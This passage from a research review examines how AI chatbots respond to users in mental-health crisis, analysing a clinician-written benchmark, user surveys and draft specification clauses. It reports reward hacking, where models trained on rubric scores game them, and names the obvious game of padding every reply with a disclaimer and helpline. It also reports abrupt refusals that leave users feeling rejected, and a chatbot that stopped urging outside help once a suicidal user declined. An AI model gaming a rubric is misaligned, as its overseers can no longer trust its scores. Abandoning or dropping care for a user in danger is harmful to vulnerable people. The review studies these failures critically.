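| Actionable resources | Correct crisis resources for the user's location | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Identification | Recognizing the distress and what kind it is | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Compassionate engagement | Empathy without flattery or seeming too human | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Harmless response | No dangerous suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
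| Moralization | No shaming or condescension | 98.2% | 99.2% |

Models did best when they only had to avoid something and worse when they had to offer the user something. Rein and colleagues argue that the largest shortfalls reflect developers' choices more than the limits of the technology, since at least one model on the market does much better than the median. Their argument is convincing for disclaimers, because any of these models can write a sentence saying it isn't a clinician, yet 22 of the 25 met between 5.4% and 10.9% of the disclaimer criteria.

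It is unclear whether those 22 are making a mistake. The drafting model put a disclaimer criterion in every rubric. Clinicians usually kept it but cut its weight, and disclaimers make up about 5% of the total. Leaving these criteria out of the scoring raises a model's score by at most 3.9 points and doesn't change the ranking. Some experts want frequent reminders. Ursula Whiteside told Psychiatric Times (2025) that a chatbot should repeat every time that it is a machine and that human connection matters.

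The median model scored 94.5% for harmless responses, which means it still failed more than one in twenty of these criteria by weight. The formula also has no special penalty for harm, so in a typical 120-point rubric, a reply that fails a 10-point harmlessness criterion could still score 92%. Axios' *Study* (2026), discussing Transluce's evaluation, similarly reports that adding a hotline or an expression of concern doesn't solve the problem on its own.

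Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, and each of these scored zero. The rate was 34.2% for conversations that the benchmark labels as an escalation pattern, but only 0.8% for those about suicide planning. A filter was probably blocking the replies, though Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. A test that counted refusals as safe would have passed all of these empty replies. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned empty replies in 1.7% of attempts. It scored higher overall than Fable 5, but slightly lower on the conversations that both versions answered.

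### The recognition-action gap

When the benchmark came out, Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but "frequently fail to refer users to resources". The main figure behind this is what Rein and colleagues call the recognition-action gap. They took the conversations in which the final reply met every identification criterion, so that the model had fully recognized the crisis, and counted how many of those replies missed at least one resources criterion:

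gap = recognized conversations with a missed resources criterion / all recognized conversations

Across all the models, this was 12,824 of 36,337 conversations, or 35.3%. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

A reply that misses a criterion may still help the user. If the clinician wanted both a crisis line and advice to contact a particular kind of specialist, a reply with only the crisis line would count toward the gap. In 38% of the gap conversations, the final reply met some but not all of the resources criteria.

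Rein and colleagues also read a random sample of 200 gap conversations to see what the models had offered. They counted any encouragement to contact a crisis line, emergency services, a professional or someone the user trusts.

| What the user received | Share of the 200 conversations |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
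| A crisis line or emergency services, anywhere in the conversation | 77.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency services in the final reply | 58.5% |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |

If the sample is representative, only about 2% of recognized conversations both fell into the gap and offered no route to human help at all, and about 6% offered none in the final reply. The paper's own check contradicts its abstract, which states that the model "failed to route the user toward human help" in all of the 35.3%.

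The 8.0% may be too low. A language model did most of the coding, and one of the researchers checked 20 of the 200 conversations. The two agreed in 19 of the 20 on whether the reply offered any route, but in only 14 on whether the danger was imminent. In all six disagreements, the researcher coded the danger as imminent and the language model didn't. Imminence matters because a suggestion to see a therapist may be adequate for someone with passing thoughts of suicide but not for someone about to act on them. The two still agreed on adequacy in 19 of the 20, so the error may be small.

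### The models usually preferred their own replies

A model might leave out a step because it can't tell a reply that includes the step from one that doesn't. Rein and colleagues tested this with 22 of the models on 120 conversations. For a criterion that a model's reply had missed, they showed the model that reply and the clinician's reference reply, which met the criterion. The two replies were unlabeled and in random order. They asked the model which was the better message to send. In a separate question, they gave it the criterion and asked which reply met it.

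The analysis weighted each missed criterion by its importance and excluded Llama 4 Maverick, which often couldn't tell a deliberately weak reply from a clinician's. For 85.0% of the missed weight, the model identified the reply that met the criterion but didn't choose it as the better message. For 4.1%, it couldn't identify that reply even when given the criterion. For the remaining 11%, it chose the clinician's reply over its own.

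The models could nearly always detect the difference, but it rarely changed their choice. Their explanations explicitly defended leaving the step out in 39.4% of cases about resources and 17.9% of cases about disclaimers.

The 85.0% probably overstates how much the models disagree with the criteria, because the two replies differed in many other ways. When Rein and colleagues replaced the clinician's reply with another model's reply that met the same criterion, the share of cases in which models chose the alternative rose from 10.4% to 34.0%. The models therefore rejected some replies because of how the clinicians wrote. Models also chose the alternative more often when it was longer than their own reply. Some models seem to choose largely from a fixed preference for one side. When neither reply met the criterion, three models never chose the other reply and one always did.

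A cleaner test would take the model's own reply, add only the missing step, and ask whether the addition improves it.

The models' choices also can't count as a second clinical opinion, because the training that shapes a model's replies is likely to affect which replies it picks. A model rewarded for brief replies that mention a helpline only when danger seems imminent will tend both to write such replies and to prefer them. The probe is good evidence that the omissions are consistent rather than accidental, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

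### Whether the models fall short or the standards differ

On one reading, the models fall short of good crisis care. The clinicians who wrote the criteria have experience with people in distress, and some models meet most of the criteria that others miss. Rein and colleagues also cite a separate test that found the same pattern in ten general-purpose models. Those models were best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care. Whiteside likewise advises that chatbots direct users more firmly toward human contact as their distress rises.

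On the other reading, the rubric and the models apply different standards for when to escalate. All but 4 of the 718 rubrics contain a resources criterion, although the conversations include 40 about fear of death, 21 about grief and 20 about self-worth. Under the 988 Lifeline's risk standards, even suicidal desire alone doesn't signal high risk. Showing a crisis line also has little data behind it, according to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety*, which describes it as the "gold standard" for a safe response. In the Lifeline interviews, referrals to mental health services were not significantly linked to how callers fared, although referring someone to treatment is different from giving them a crisis number.

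Both readings are partly right. If someone in immediate danger gets no crisis line, emergency number or advice to have another person come over, the reply is poor by either standard, but this happened in a small minority of the conversations. Most of the 35.3% are replies that offered some human help, but not exactly what the clinician wanted or not in the final message. For those, the benchmark can't show who is right.

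Part of the problem is that the benchmark doesn't test whether clinicians would choose the same criteria. A single clinician wrote each rubric. Reviewers checked that the criteria were clear and the weights sensible, and three other clinicians later judged whether replies met the criteria in 75 of the conversations. But nobody asked several clinicians to write rubrics independently for the same conversation. If one required a crisis line for a grieving user and another required only a suggestion to phone a friend, the size of the gap would depend on whose rubric the researchers used.

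### How much clinicians agreed

Even with the criteria fixed, clinicians agreed only moderately about whether replies met them. Two clinicians gave the same verdict 83.4% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.64, slightly below the 0.67 minimum that Krippendorff recommended for his similar measure.

The clinicians agreed well on resources (kappa 0.77), because it is easy to check whether a reply includes a phone number. They agreed much less on identification (kappa 0.33). The guidelines didn't specify whether a reply had to name the danger or could just act on it. If an assistant asks the father, "Can you ask your brother to come over tonight?", one clinician may count this as recognizing the risk and another may not. This disagreement also affects the recognition-action gap, because only conversations in which the assistant recognized the risk count toward it.

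The LLM judges agreed with the clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.73). The model ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because a second panel with three different judges scored the median model at 66.6% instead of 71.4% but left the ranking almost unchanged.

A reply's score is only weakly related to a clinician's overall opinion of it. The clinicians also recorded whether they would send each reply. Replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for those they would not. In a random pair with one reply from each group, the reply the clinician would send has the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

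The question about sending may be at fault, because clinicians' agreement on it was barely above chance (a kappa of about 0.05). Their agreement on whether a reply was safe was even lower (about 0.03). Clinicians seem able to agree on whether a reply contains a crisis line without agreeing on whether the reply is good. Rein and colleagues accept that their score measures whether replies meet the criteria rather than the care they deliver, and they plan to study clinicians' overall judgments.

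### Long replies, final replies and fixed users

Longer replies tend to score higher because they have room for more of the required content. This held even when the same model answered the same message three times. Muse Spark 1.2's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and the model fell from first place to seventh after scores were adjusted for length. The adjustment probably goes too far, since a crisis line or a coping step takes some words to explain. Length hardly affects the recognition-action gap, which is 36.5% for the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7% for the longest.

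A reply of 747 words takes about three minutes to read, which is hard for someone who can barely concentrate. The more successful counselors at Crisis Text Line answered opening messages in about 16 words. Like them, an assistant can ask a question and wait for the answer.

The three highest-scoring models all come from Meta. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, which ran the benchmark. Scale said then that it would remain independent, though the deal would also expand its business with Meta (Fortune, 2025). The paper doesn't mention the stake. Rein and colleagues checked whether the Meta model among the judges had favored Meta's other models and found no sign of it. The second panel, which included no Meta model, ranked the same top five models in the same order. Response length is a more likely explanation for at least part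 of the lead.

In longer conversations, DistressBench scores only the final reply. An assistant that gives the 988 number in its first reply but not in its last loses the points for it. In 21% of the multi-message conversations in the sample of 200, the assistant gave some route to help in an earlier reply but not in the final one. Repeating the number might help a person who has become more desperate, but it might also annoy them, as repeated suggestions annoyed some of the young people LaForge and colleagues interviewed.

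Rein and colleagues also tried giving credit for anything the assistant had said before its final reply. This changed 202 of 1,500 verdicts, nearly all from missed to met. The clinicians' verdicts matched the final-reply rule much better, but the clinicians had been told to grade only the final reply, so the match doesn't show that the rule is right.

The user's messages are also fixed, because the clinician wrote them before the model had said anything. If the assistant asks, "Are you somewhere safe?", the user's next message may not answer it. Rein and colleagues tested a sample of conversations to make sure the fixed messages stayed plausible, but a message can be plausible without answering the question. An assistant therefore gains little from asking good questions.

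Using fixed messages makes the comparison fair but keeps the conversations short. Rein and colleagues separately published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one Google model misbehave. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting the model to go along with the user in a crisis instead of intervening. Three messages may therefore be too few to reveal some problems, though the results don't show how often these failures happen to ordinary users, because the testers were trying to cause them.

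### Required elements or fit to the person

DistressBench mostly measures whether a reply contains what a clinician decided in advance it should contain. Each rubric applies to only one conversation, so some criteria depend on the person. For example, a clinician can require the reply to respond to the father's week without his children. This improves on the "broad, predefined criteria" that OpenAI says most evaluations in this field use.

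But the judges are told to grade substance rather than phrasing, and to give no credit for partly meeting a criterion. A stock sentence and a thoughtful one therefore earn the same points if both contain the required element. A mismatch between the reply's tone and the user's was associated with lower ratings at Crisis Text Line, but on DistressBench a reply would lose points for it only if a clinician had written a criterion that covered tone.

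Two short replies to the father show the difference. The first says that the assistant is not a clinician and gives him a crisis line number. It scores 25 of 60 points (42%) on the invented rubric, although it closely resembles a reply that OpenAI lists as breaking its rules. The second says that the house must feel very empty this week and asks whether he is thinking about killing himself. It scores 20 points (33%) because it meets only the criteria for recognition and empathy. A crisis counselor might well begin with the second reply and give him the number after hearing his answer.

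A good argument for the rubric's order of priorities is that the father may never write back. The first reply would then have given him a number to call, while the second would have left him with a question. A reply could also give the number and ask the question in three sentences. A clinician who wanted the question could add a criterion for it, and some of the real rubrics may have one. But a fixed list can't give credit for the right next step when that step depends on an answer the user hasn't given yet.

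The difference would matter more if a developer trained a model to score well. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, warned in September 2026 that models trained on rubric scores can learn to game them, so that the judge's scores keep rising while the replies get worse. The obvious way to game DistressBench would be to put a disclaimer, a helpline, a coping exercise and a sympathetic sentence in every reply. Rein and colleagues don't license the benchmark for training, and they have kept half the conversations private.

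## What distressed users report about AI support

DistressBench compares a reply with what clinicians think it should contain, but no distressed person reads the reply. People who have turned to AI in distress can describe how it responded and what they did next. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on an analysis of Reddit posts followed by a survey of 202 US adults.

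The researchers collected 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities on topics such as depression, therapy and AI companions. Software picked out 2,008 that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress, and the researchers used 230 of those to develop 27 codes for what people described. When three researchers coded the same 100 posts, their agreement was low (an alpha of 0.48 for the 27 codes and 0.56 for the eight broader categories). The posts therefore can't show how common any experience is. The researchers used them mainly to develop the survey questions.

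Everyone in the survey had recent mental health concerns and had used an AI chatbot for emotional support in the past year. During that year, 51.5% had suicidal thoughts and 10.4% stayed in a psychiatric hospital or ward. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

### Why they turned to AI

The most common reason, selected by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Fear of judgment or misunderstanding came next, at 53.0%. Fewer people said that professional help was unaffordable (30.7%) or not available soon enough (29.2%). The survey listed more reasons about other people than about access, so the totals for the two groups are hard to compare. But more people selected not wanting to burden others than any single access reason.

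Only 40.1% of the sample said they had nobody they trusted, so at least a fifth wanted to avoid burdening others despite having someone they trusted. Some participants (21.3%) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One feared being admitted to a hospital because nobody else could look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease. A helpline number would not resolve that fear and might add to it.

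*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found similar reasons in 53 written accounts of turning to AI during a mental health crisis. About a third of the writers feared judgment, a third had no professional or friend available at the time, and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. The burden figure may be lower than in the survey because the writers had to raise the concern themselves instead of ticking a box. One woman was having problems with her boyfriend, who was her only support.

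For most people, AI seems to be one source of support among several. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults under 50 and found that 35% used AI for mental health support at least weekly, but about 60% named family among their usual sources of support. Heavy use was more common among those with suicidal thoughts. In the smaller survey, 16.3% said AI was their only source of mental health support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The survey can't show whether AI had replaced support from other people or whether they had no one else to turn to.

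### Benefits and harms

Varadarajan and colleagues report that 74.8% of participants found their conversations with AI helpful or relieving often or very often, while 3.0% found them harmful or destabilizing that often. Participants with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits.

The harms were less evenly spread. Participants were asked about three kinds of harmful AI behavior, and 54.0% had experienced at least one, if only rarely. The most common was reinforcing an ungrounded belief (46.0%), followed by encouraging or normalizing something harmful (28.2%) and discouraging the person from talking to others (14.4%). Among people with active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% had experienced at least one, compared with 44.1% of those without. The figure was 90.5% among people who had been in a psychiatric hospital, though there were only 21 of them. People with suicidal thoughts also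 reported more reliance on AI and more destabilizing conversations.

How often people used AI for emotional support doesn't explain the difference, because it was unrelated to how much harmful behavior they reported from the AI. What they talked about might explain it. An AI has more chances to respond badly, such as by normalizing self-harm, when somebody describes wanting to die than when somebody asks for help with an argument at work. The survey didn't record conversation topics, so it can't test this.

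It is also possible that harmful replies made some people's suicidal thoughts worse. The survey asked about everything at one time, so it can't show whether the harmful replies came before or after the suicidal thoughts or the hospital stay. A third possibility is that people in a darker state of mind remember conversations as worse than they were. But they would probably also remember fewer benefits, and they didn't.

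The harm figures may be too low. Participants had to recall a year of conversations, and the researchers didn't see any of them. Anyone still convinced of an ungrounded belief would probably answer no when asked whether an AI had reinforced one, because they wouldn't recognize it as ungrounded. People too unwell to take an online survey are missing. The researchers also didn't separate the results by chatbot, so a developer can't tell whether its own product was responsible.

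### Generic replies

Most participants (81.2%) had received generic or repetitive replies at least rarely, and 64% of those said that AI shouldn't respond that way. People who received them more often also reported more negative outcomes, such as feeling worse, more alone or more stuck. The correlation was moderate (r = .37) and remained after the researchers adjusted for distress, suicidal thoughts and how much people used AI.

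Excessive agreement correlated with negative outcomes (r = .39) about as strongly as generic replies did. Varadarajan and colleagues therefore argue that generic replies behaved more like a safety problem than a user experience problem.

The correlation doesn't prove that generic replies do harm. People whose problems aren't improving may keep raising them and getting the same advice, and so report both repetition and feeling stuck. The link between macros and poor outcomes in the Dutch helpline's chats is ambiguous in the same way.

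The survey question was also broad, covering replies that were generic or repetitive and replies that "mostly restated what I had said". Restating resembles reflection, a standard part of active listening, so a developer who responded to this finding by adding more reflection could make the problem worse. One participant complained that the chatbot didn't continue from their last conversation and gave the same answers again, which is a memory problem that better wording wouldn't fix.

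Few of these replies were literally scripted, since a language model normally composes each one afresh, but they can still feel scripted to users. Helping people organize their thoughts was the behavior most consistently linked to good outcomes (r = .35), and it is hard to do with a stock sentence. Among the 98 people who answered a question about suicidal or self-harm urges, it was also the behavior most strongly linked to having delayed acting on those urges.

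### Referrals and what people did next

Suggesting professional or crisis support was one of the most common things the AI did, and 89.1% of participants had experienced it. Of those, 80.3% said an AI should do this and 18.0% said it depended on the situation. (The paper's text gives 97.9% endorsement, which is close to the sum of the two.)

Yet people who received such suggestions were not detectably more likely to contact a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), where 1 means the odds were the same however often the AI made the suggestion. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of contacting a professional, that interval corresponds to a chance of 40% to 65%, so the result is compatible with a useful effect as well as with none.

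When the AI suggested a friend, relative or peer, people were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted. The odds ratio was 2.00 (1.34 to 3.49), which would turn an even chance into about two in three. Varadarajan and colleagues don't specify how much more exposure to these suggestions the ratio represents, so it can't be read as the effect of adding one such sentence to a reply. Contacting a professional was also more strongly linked to the AI suggesting a friend or relative than to it suggesting a professional.

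This could happen even if the suggestion didn't work. An AI is more likely to say "Could you call your sister?" to a user who has mentioned a sister, and people with a sister they can call are more likely to call one. Professional referrals went to nearly everybody, including many people already in therapy. If the AI made them most often to the people in the worst state, who may be the least able to act on them, referrals could look useless even if they helped.

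The written accounts also suggest that people rarely act on a helpline number. After their conversations, 20% of the writers sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, but none reported contacting a helpline, even when the AI had repeatedly suggested it. One found the repetition frustrating and went to sleep. But only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts, so many of the others may not have thought a helpline was meant for them. The study also recruited people because they had turned to AI in a crisis, so a crisis in which someone called 988 straight away would not have qualified them.

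Ajmani and colleagues conclude that AI should act as a bridge to human contact, for example by helping the user choose one person to approach and work out what to say. The experts they interviewed made similar suggestions. Neither study tested this approach, but it fits the reasons people gave for using AI, since someone who fears being a burden may find it easier to send a short message they have already drafted.

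Current chatbots rarely ask users what is stopping them from getting help. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All 17 chatbots referred the user to outside help, nearly always in the first reply, but they differed widely in how long they persisted. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help after a refusal, only 2.0% included a question about obstacles to doing so.

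### Six replies to a suicide disclosure

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to imagine that someone tells a chatbot they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to. Participants ranked six possible replies from most to least appropriate. The researchers grouped the replies into two sets of three:

| Resources or handoff | Engagement or tailoring |
|---|---|
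| Acknowledge the person, then show standard crisis resources | Ask a few safety and context questions, then give tailored resources |
| Show standard crisis resources immediately | Ask what kind of help the person wants and stay present while offering options |
| Connect the person to a human immediately | Continue talking, and give resources only if asked or if danger becomes clear |

Respondents ranked acknowledgment followed by standard resources highest overall, and immediate resources second. They were split on immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

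The reply that participants preferred opens with an acknowledgment, which can respond to what the person has said, and then gives resources, which can be the same for everybody. The acknowledgment may be why they preferred it to a reply that gave resources immediately, but the survey didn't ask for their reasons.

To compare groups, the researchers calculated a preference score:

score = average rank of the three engagement replies − average rank of the three resource replies

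Rank 1 is the best, so a positive score means a person preferred replies that offered resources or a handoff. Ranking all three of these replies at the top gives a score of +3 (5 − 2), and ranking them at the bottom gives −3. The average was +1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with them, and +0.07 among people with two or more markers of risk.

A score near zero means that people at high risk ranked the two sets about equally on average, not that they rejected help. The engagement set includes asking safety questions before giving tailored resources, which is close to what a 988 counselor does. Someone who prefers that reply to a standard list of phone numbers lowers the score without wanting less help.

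A preference also doesn't show which reply would benefit people. The question was about an imaginary person, and participants answered it when they were well enough to take a survey. A crisis can also affect what someone wants. Nepal and colleagues describe help negation, in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. If that is happening here, the people with the weakest preference for handoff may include some who need it most.

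Survey participants seem to want promises of confidentiality that an honest assistant often couldn't make. Of those whose AI had promised them confidentiality, 69.9% said an AI should do so, but a company may well keep the conversations or let staff review them. Participants also rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations as the most important of seven qualities. Those who received promises of confidentiality more often were also more reliant on AI.

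Users' preferences are still useful evidence, because people can only benefit from help they are willing to use. People who have been through a crisis may also know about drawbacks that clinicians overlook. One user in Tang, Qian and colleagues' *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) avoided 988 because it had once checked her location and she feared a visit from the police. A small minority of callers do have police or an ambulance sent to them without their consent. An assistant that explained this would help her decide better than one that only repeated the number.

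### When the assistant refuses

Some users object more to the way the conversation stops than to the referral. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". A user confides in a chatbot that responds warmly, and comes to trust it. Then something the user writes triggers a safety rule, and the chatbot ends the conversation or switches to a stock message with a helpline number. The user may feel rejected just after disclosing something painful, and may become less willing to confide in anyone. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics forbids.

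An alternative proposal is for the chatbot to explain its limits before any crisis arises. If a rule later applies, the chatbot would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain the rule in plain language, and offer two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to someone the person trusts or planning a call to a helpline.

The argument is plausible, but the paper is a viewpoint based on users' reports and counseling theory. It has no data on outcomes and presents the proposal as a hypothesis for others to test. Under the proposal, a person in immediate danger could have to get through several gentle messages before seeing an emergency number. A fixed series of stages could also soon feel as scripted as the refusal it replaced.

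Some distressed users report feeling rejected or unsupported after turning to a chatbot. In Song, Pendse and colleagues' *The Typing Cure* (2024), a woman in Nigeria said ChatGPT flagged messages about suicide and did not answer them, which left her feeling alone and unsupported. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, found 12 with stress related to AI. Three of the 12 said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot exchange that felt rejecting or invalidating. The audit had no comparison group, and the replies that felt rejecting may not have been refusals.

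The most detailed account comes from Tang and colleagues, who surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals and then conducted 16 interviews. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal. Some described shame or the loss of a friend. One user who was told to see a doctor felt "infantilized" because he already knew that doctors existed. The professionals mostly supported referring people to human care, though one said that giving only a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them".

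Survey participants also rated example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave them an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint, even though the examples came mainly from complaints in the news and on Reddit. The two groups together expected the long-term effects to be better than the short-term ones (4.07 against 3.49). One user was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, and a rating collected that night would have been negative, but he later decided the advice had been right and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, so he had somewhere to go.

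Abrupt endings may be less common now than when many of these users experienced them. OpenAI's 2025 rules barred the assistant from quitting such a conversation, although some systems in DistressBench still gave empty replies in 2026. In Nepal and colleagues' conversations, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies after the user had turned down help. The chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. Such a chatbot would not leave these users feeling abandoned, but it gives the many who came to AI to avoid burdening other people little reason to reconsider.

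## What a model specification can take from this evidence

A developer has to decide in advance how the assistant should respond to distressed users, including what it should do when a suicidal user turns down help. Most of the evidence that could guide these decisions comes from crisis lines, and some of it applies to an assistant much better than the rest.

### Where an assistant differs from a counselor

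Models sometimes leave out important questions, as some trained counselors did when they didn't ask about suicide. The counselors may have been tired or lost their nerve, which can't happen to an assistant. Yet Nepal and colleagues found that only 72.6% of chatbots' first replies to a suicide disclosure asked about the user's safety. An assistant also has no supervisor to notice what it leaves out. These omissions strengthen the crisis-line finding that general instructions are not enough, and that a service has to state its required steps and check that they are followed.

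Most crisis-line studies follow a single conversation, so their findings about timing apply less well to an assistant that someone talks to every night for months. Complaints about repetition apply more strongly to that person. Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on, according to an OpenAI finding that Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) cite in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI.

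People who contact 988 can expect a question about suicide, but most of an assistant's users came for something else, which makes for a weaker case for asking everyone. There is still a stronger case for asking users who show signs of risk, because some callers did not mention their suicidal thoughts even on a crisis line, and someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet has less reason to.

Counselors ask for details of a suicide plan partly to decide whether to send an ambulance. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that passed suicidal users to the police or directly to a human helper, though OpenAI has since introduced Trusted Contact. Findings about rescues therefore hardly apply to AI assistants, and a full risk assessment is less useful to them than to counselors. An assistant should still ask one or two questions to decide whether to urge the user to get emergency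 help.

Memory makes it easier for an assistant to act on the findings in favor of adapting to the person. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can avoid suggesting a breathing exercise the user has already rejected. It may also know about a past suicide attempt, which Saltz and Leibowicz count among the most reliable indicators of future risk. But the American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) recommends limiting memory, because memory can create the illusion of a continuous relationship.

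Language models also tend to agree with users, so findings in favor of following the person's lead apply less well to them. A Quebec volunteer could accept a caller's despair without sharing it, but a model told to be accepting might endorse it. Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that a skilled clinician might instead say, "You feel like a burden, can we look at the evidence for that together?" A model can also agree too readily with a user about its own role. In one of Nepal and colleagues' conversations, a user with suicidal thoughts declined a crisis line, preferring to keep talking to the chatbot. Claude Opus 5 promised to stay and checked whether the user was safe, but it stopped suggesting outside help.

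### The case for handing people over

Some clinicians would conclude that a general-purpose assistant should hand over anyone in crisis rather than try to support them. The American Psychological Association warns that chatbots' ability to manage a crisis is "limited and unpredictable" and that relying solely on an app in an emergency can be dangerous. It sees no consensus that these tools can assess clinical risk or understand a person's history. It says developers should build rigorously tested escalation pathways that immediately give people contact details for human services such as 988, and should interrupt harmful conversations, including those about self-harm. In a later guide for the public, the association accepts AI as a way to organize thoughts or prepare for an appointment, but not as a replacement for licensed care, according to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using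 AI Safely in Mental Health*.

This position doesn't depend on showing that AI replies are bad. Crisis lines have some evidence of benefit, and licensed clinicians answer to a state board. No such board oversees general-purpose chatbots, and the association found that research on them doesn't yet support strong conclusions. Even a good reply could do harm if it comforts someone enough that they tell nobody else. The woman whose death NPR reported had confided her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT.

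Ursula Whiteside suggested in Psychiatric Times that a chatbot asked to act as a therapist could say that it is a machine and offer to help the user think of someone they know whom they could talk to. She also wants AI companies to put money into services such as 988, so that people there are ready to take direct handoffs.

People use assistants in a crisis even when professionals advise against it. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that some young people may have no other private or psychologically safe outlet. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that companies avoid these conversations to limit their liability, and that this can harm users with no alternative. For example, a teenager who mentions distress for the first time may feel dismissed by a standard helpline message and not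 try again.

Kaveladze and colleagues propose modeling the assistant on a community helper, such as a teacher or religious leader trained to notice warning signs, calm a distressed person and connect them to support. Their article is a commentary without outcome data, and some of the authors have potential conflicts of interest. Seven have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for LivingWorks, which sells training in suicide prevention.

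People given only a referral may also never act on it. Many crisis line callers don't, even after talking to a counselor. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) cites a study in which only 35% of suicidal callers given a new mental health referral had made or kept an appointment two to four weeks later. In a later study covered by Spahn and colleagues' *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, 44% of callers with a referral went on to use mental health care.

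An on-screen link to a helpline may work less well. About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test on the Dutch helpline's website. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) report in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that 70% of them score high for suicidal thoughts but fewer than 10% go to the page about contacting the helpline.

A more personal referral doesn't reliably solve this either. In a randomized trial, Van der Burgt and colleagues tried a brief online intervention that addressed people's reasons for not contacting the helpline. It didn't ensure that they used the link straight away, but they said they were more likely to make contact later. Cheryl King and others randomly offered some at-risk students online counseling on top of personalized feedback. The offer had no overall effect on whether students reached mental health services within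 six months. Only 21% of those offered counseling wrote to the counselor. Those who did were more likely to reach services than the others, but they may have been readier to seek help anyway. An assistant avoids part of this problem because the user is already writing to it.

There is better evidence for direct introductions, or "warm handoffs", in which a helper personally connects someone to the next source of care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Most assistants can't yet make these introductions, which is a good argument for Whiteside's proposal.

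The handoff position is right that the aim is contact with another person, and that in an emergency nothing else the assistant can offer is as important. But a bare handoff leaves the assistant with nothing to do if the user says no. The assistant can still ask about danger, listen, and help the user take one step toward contacting someone else, none of which requires it to attempt therapy.

### Nine draft clauses

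In this table, a required step must happen whenever its condition is met. A default applies unless the user's request or situation gives a reason to depart from it. Judgment means the model decides case by case.

| Subject | Draft clause | Status | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | If there are signs of suicidal thoughts, ask directly about them. If the user confirms them, ask about immediate danger. | Required step | Good that asking finds danger; little that it relieves distress |
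| Crisis service | If the user is thinking about suicide, name a service in their area and explain what contacting it involves. | Required step | Moderate that calls help; weak that naming a service leads to one |
| Wording | Write each reply for this user. Fix only contact details. | Default | Moderate, mostly correlational |
| Listening and planning | Understand the problem before suggesting solutions. Follow the user's cues about when to move on or go back. | Judgment | Weak and partly conflicting |
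| Choice | Ask permission before painful questions, and offer a few options. | Default | Weak; expert consensus |
| Honesty | Before the user relies on you in a crisis, say that you are an AI and what you can't do. Never promise confidentiality that the product doesn't provide. | Required step | Ethical case strong; little outcome evidence |
| Trusted person | Help the user choose someone safe to tell and work out what to say. | Default | Moderate, correlational |
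| Urgent help | If the user is attempting suicide or intends to act soon, put everything else aside and urge emergency help, even if they object. | Required step | Crisis-line practice and expert opinion; no trial |
| Ordinary sadness | If nothing suggests danger, respond to the sadness and help with the request. Don't add a crisis line automatically. | Judgment | Weak and indirect |

The question about suicide is a required step because helpers who had been told to ask often didn't. The clause leaves the wording open, but the question has to be direct. An indirect question such as "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" makes it hard to answer yes. The clause doesn't require the assistant to keep asking. After users declined outside help, the Claude models in Nepal and colleagues' study asked about safety in nearly every reply. It is unclear whether this protects people or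 wears them down.

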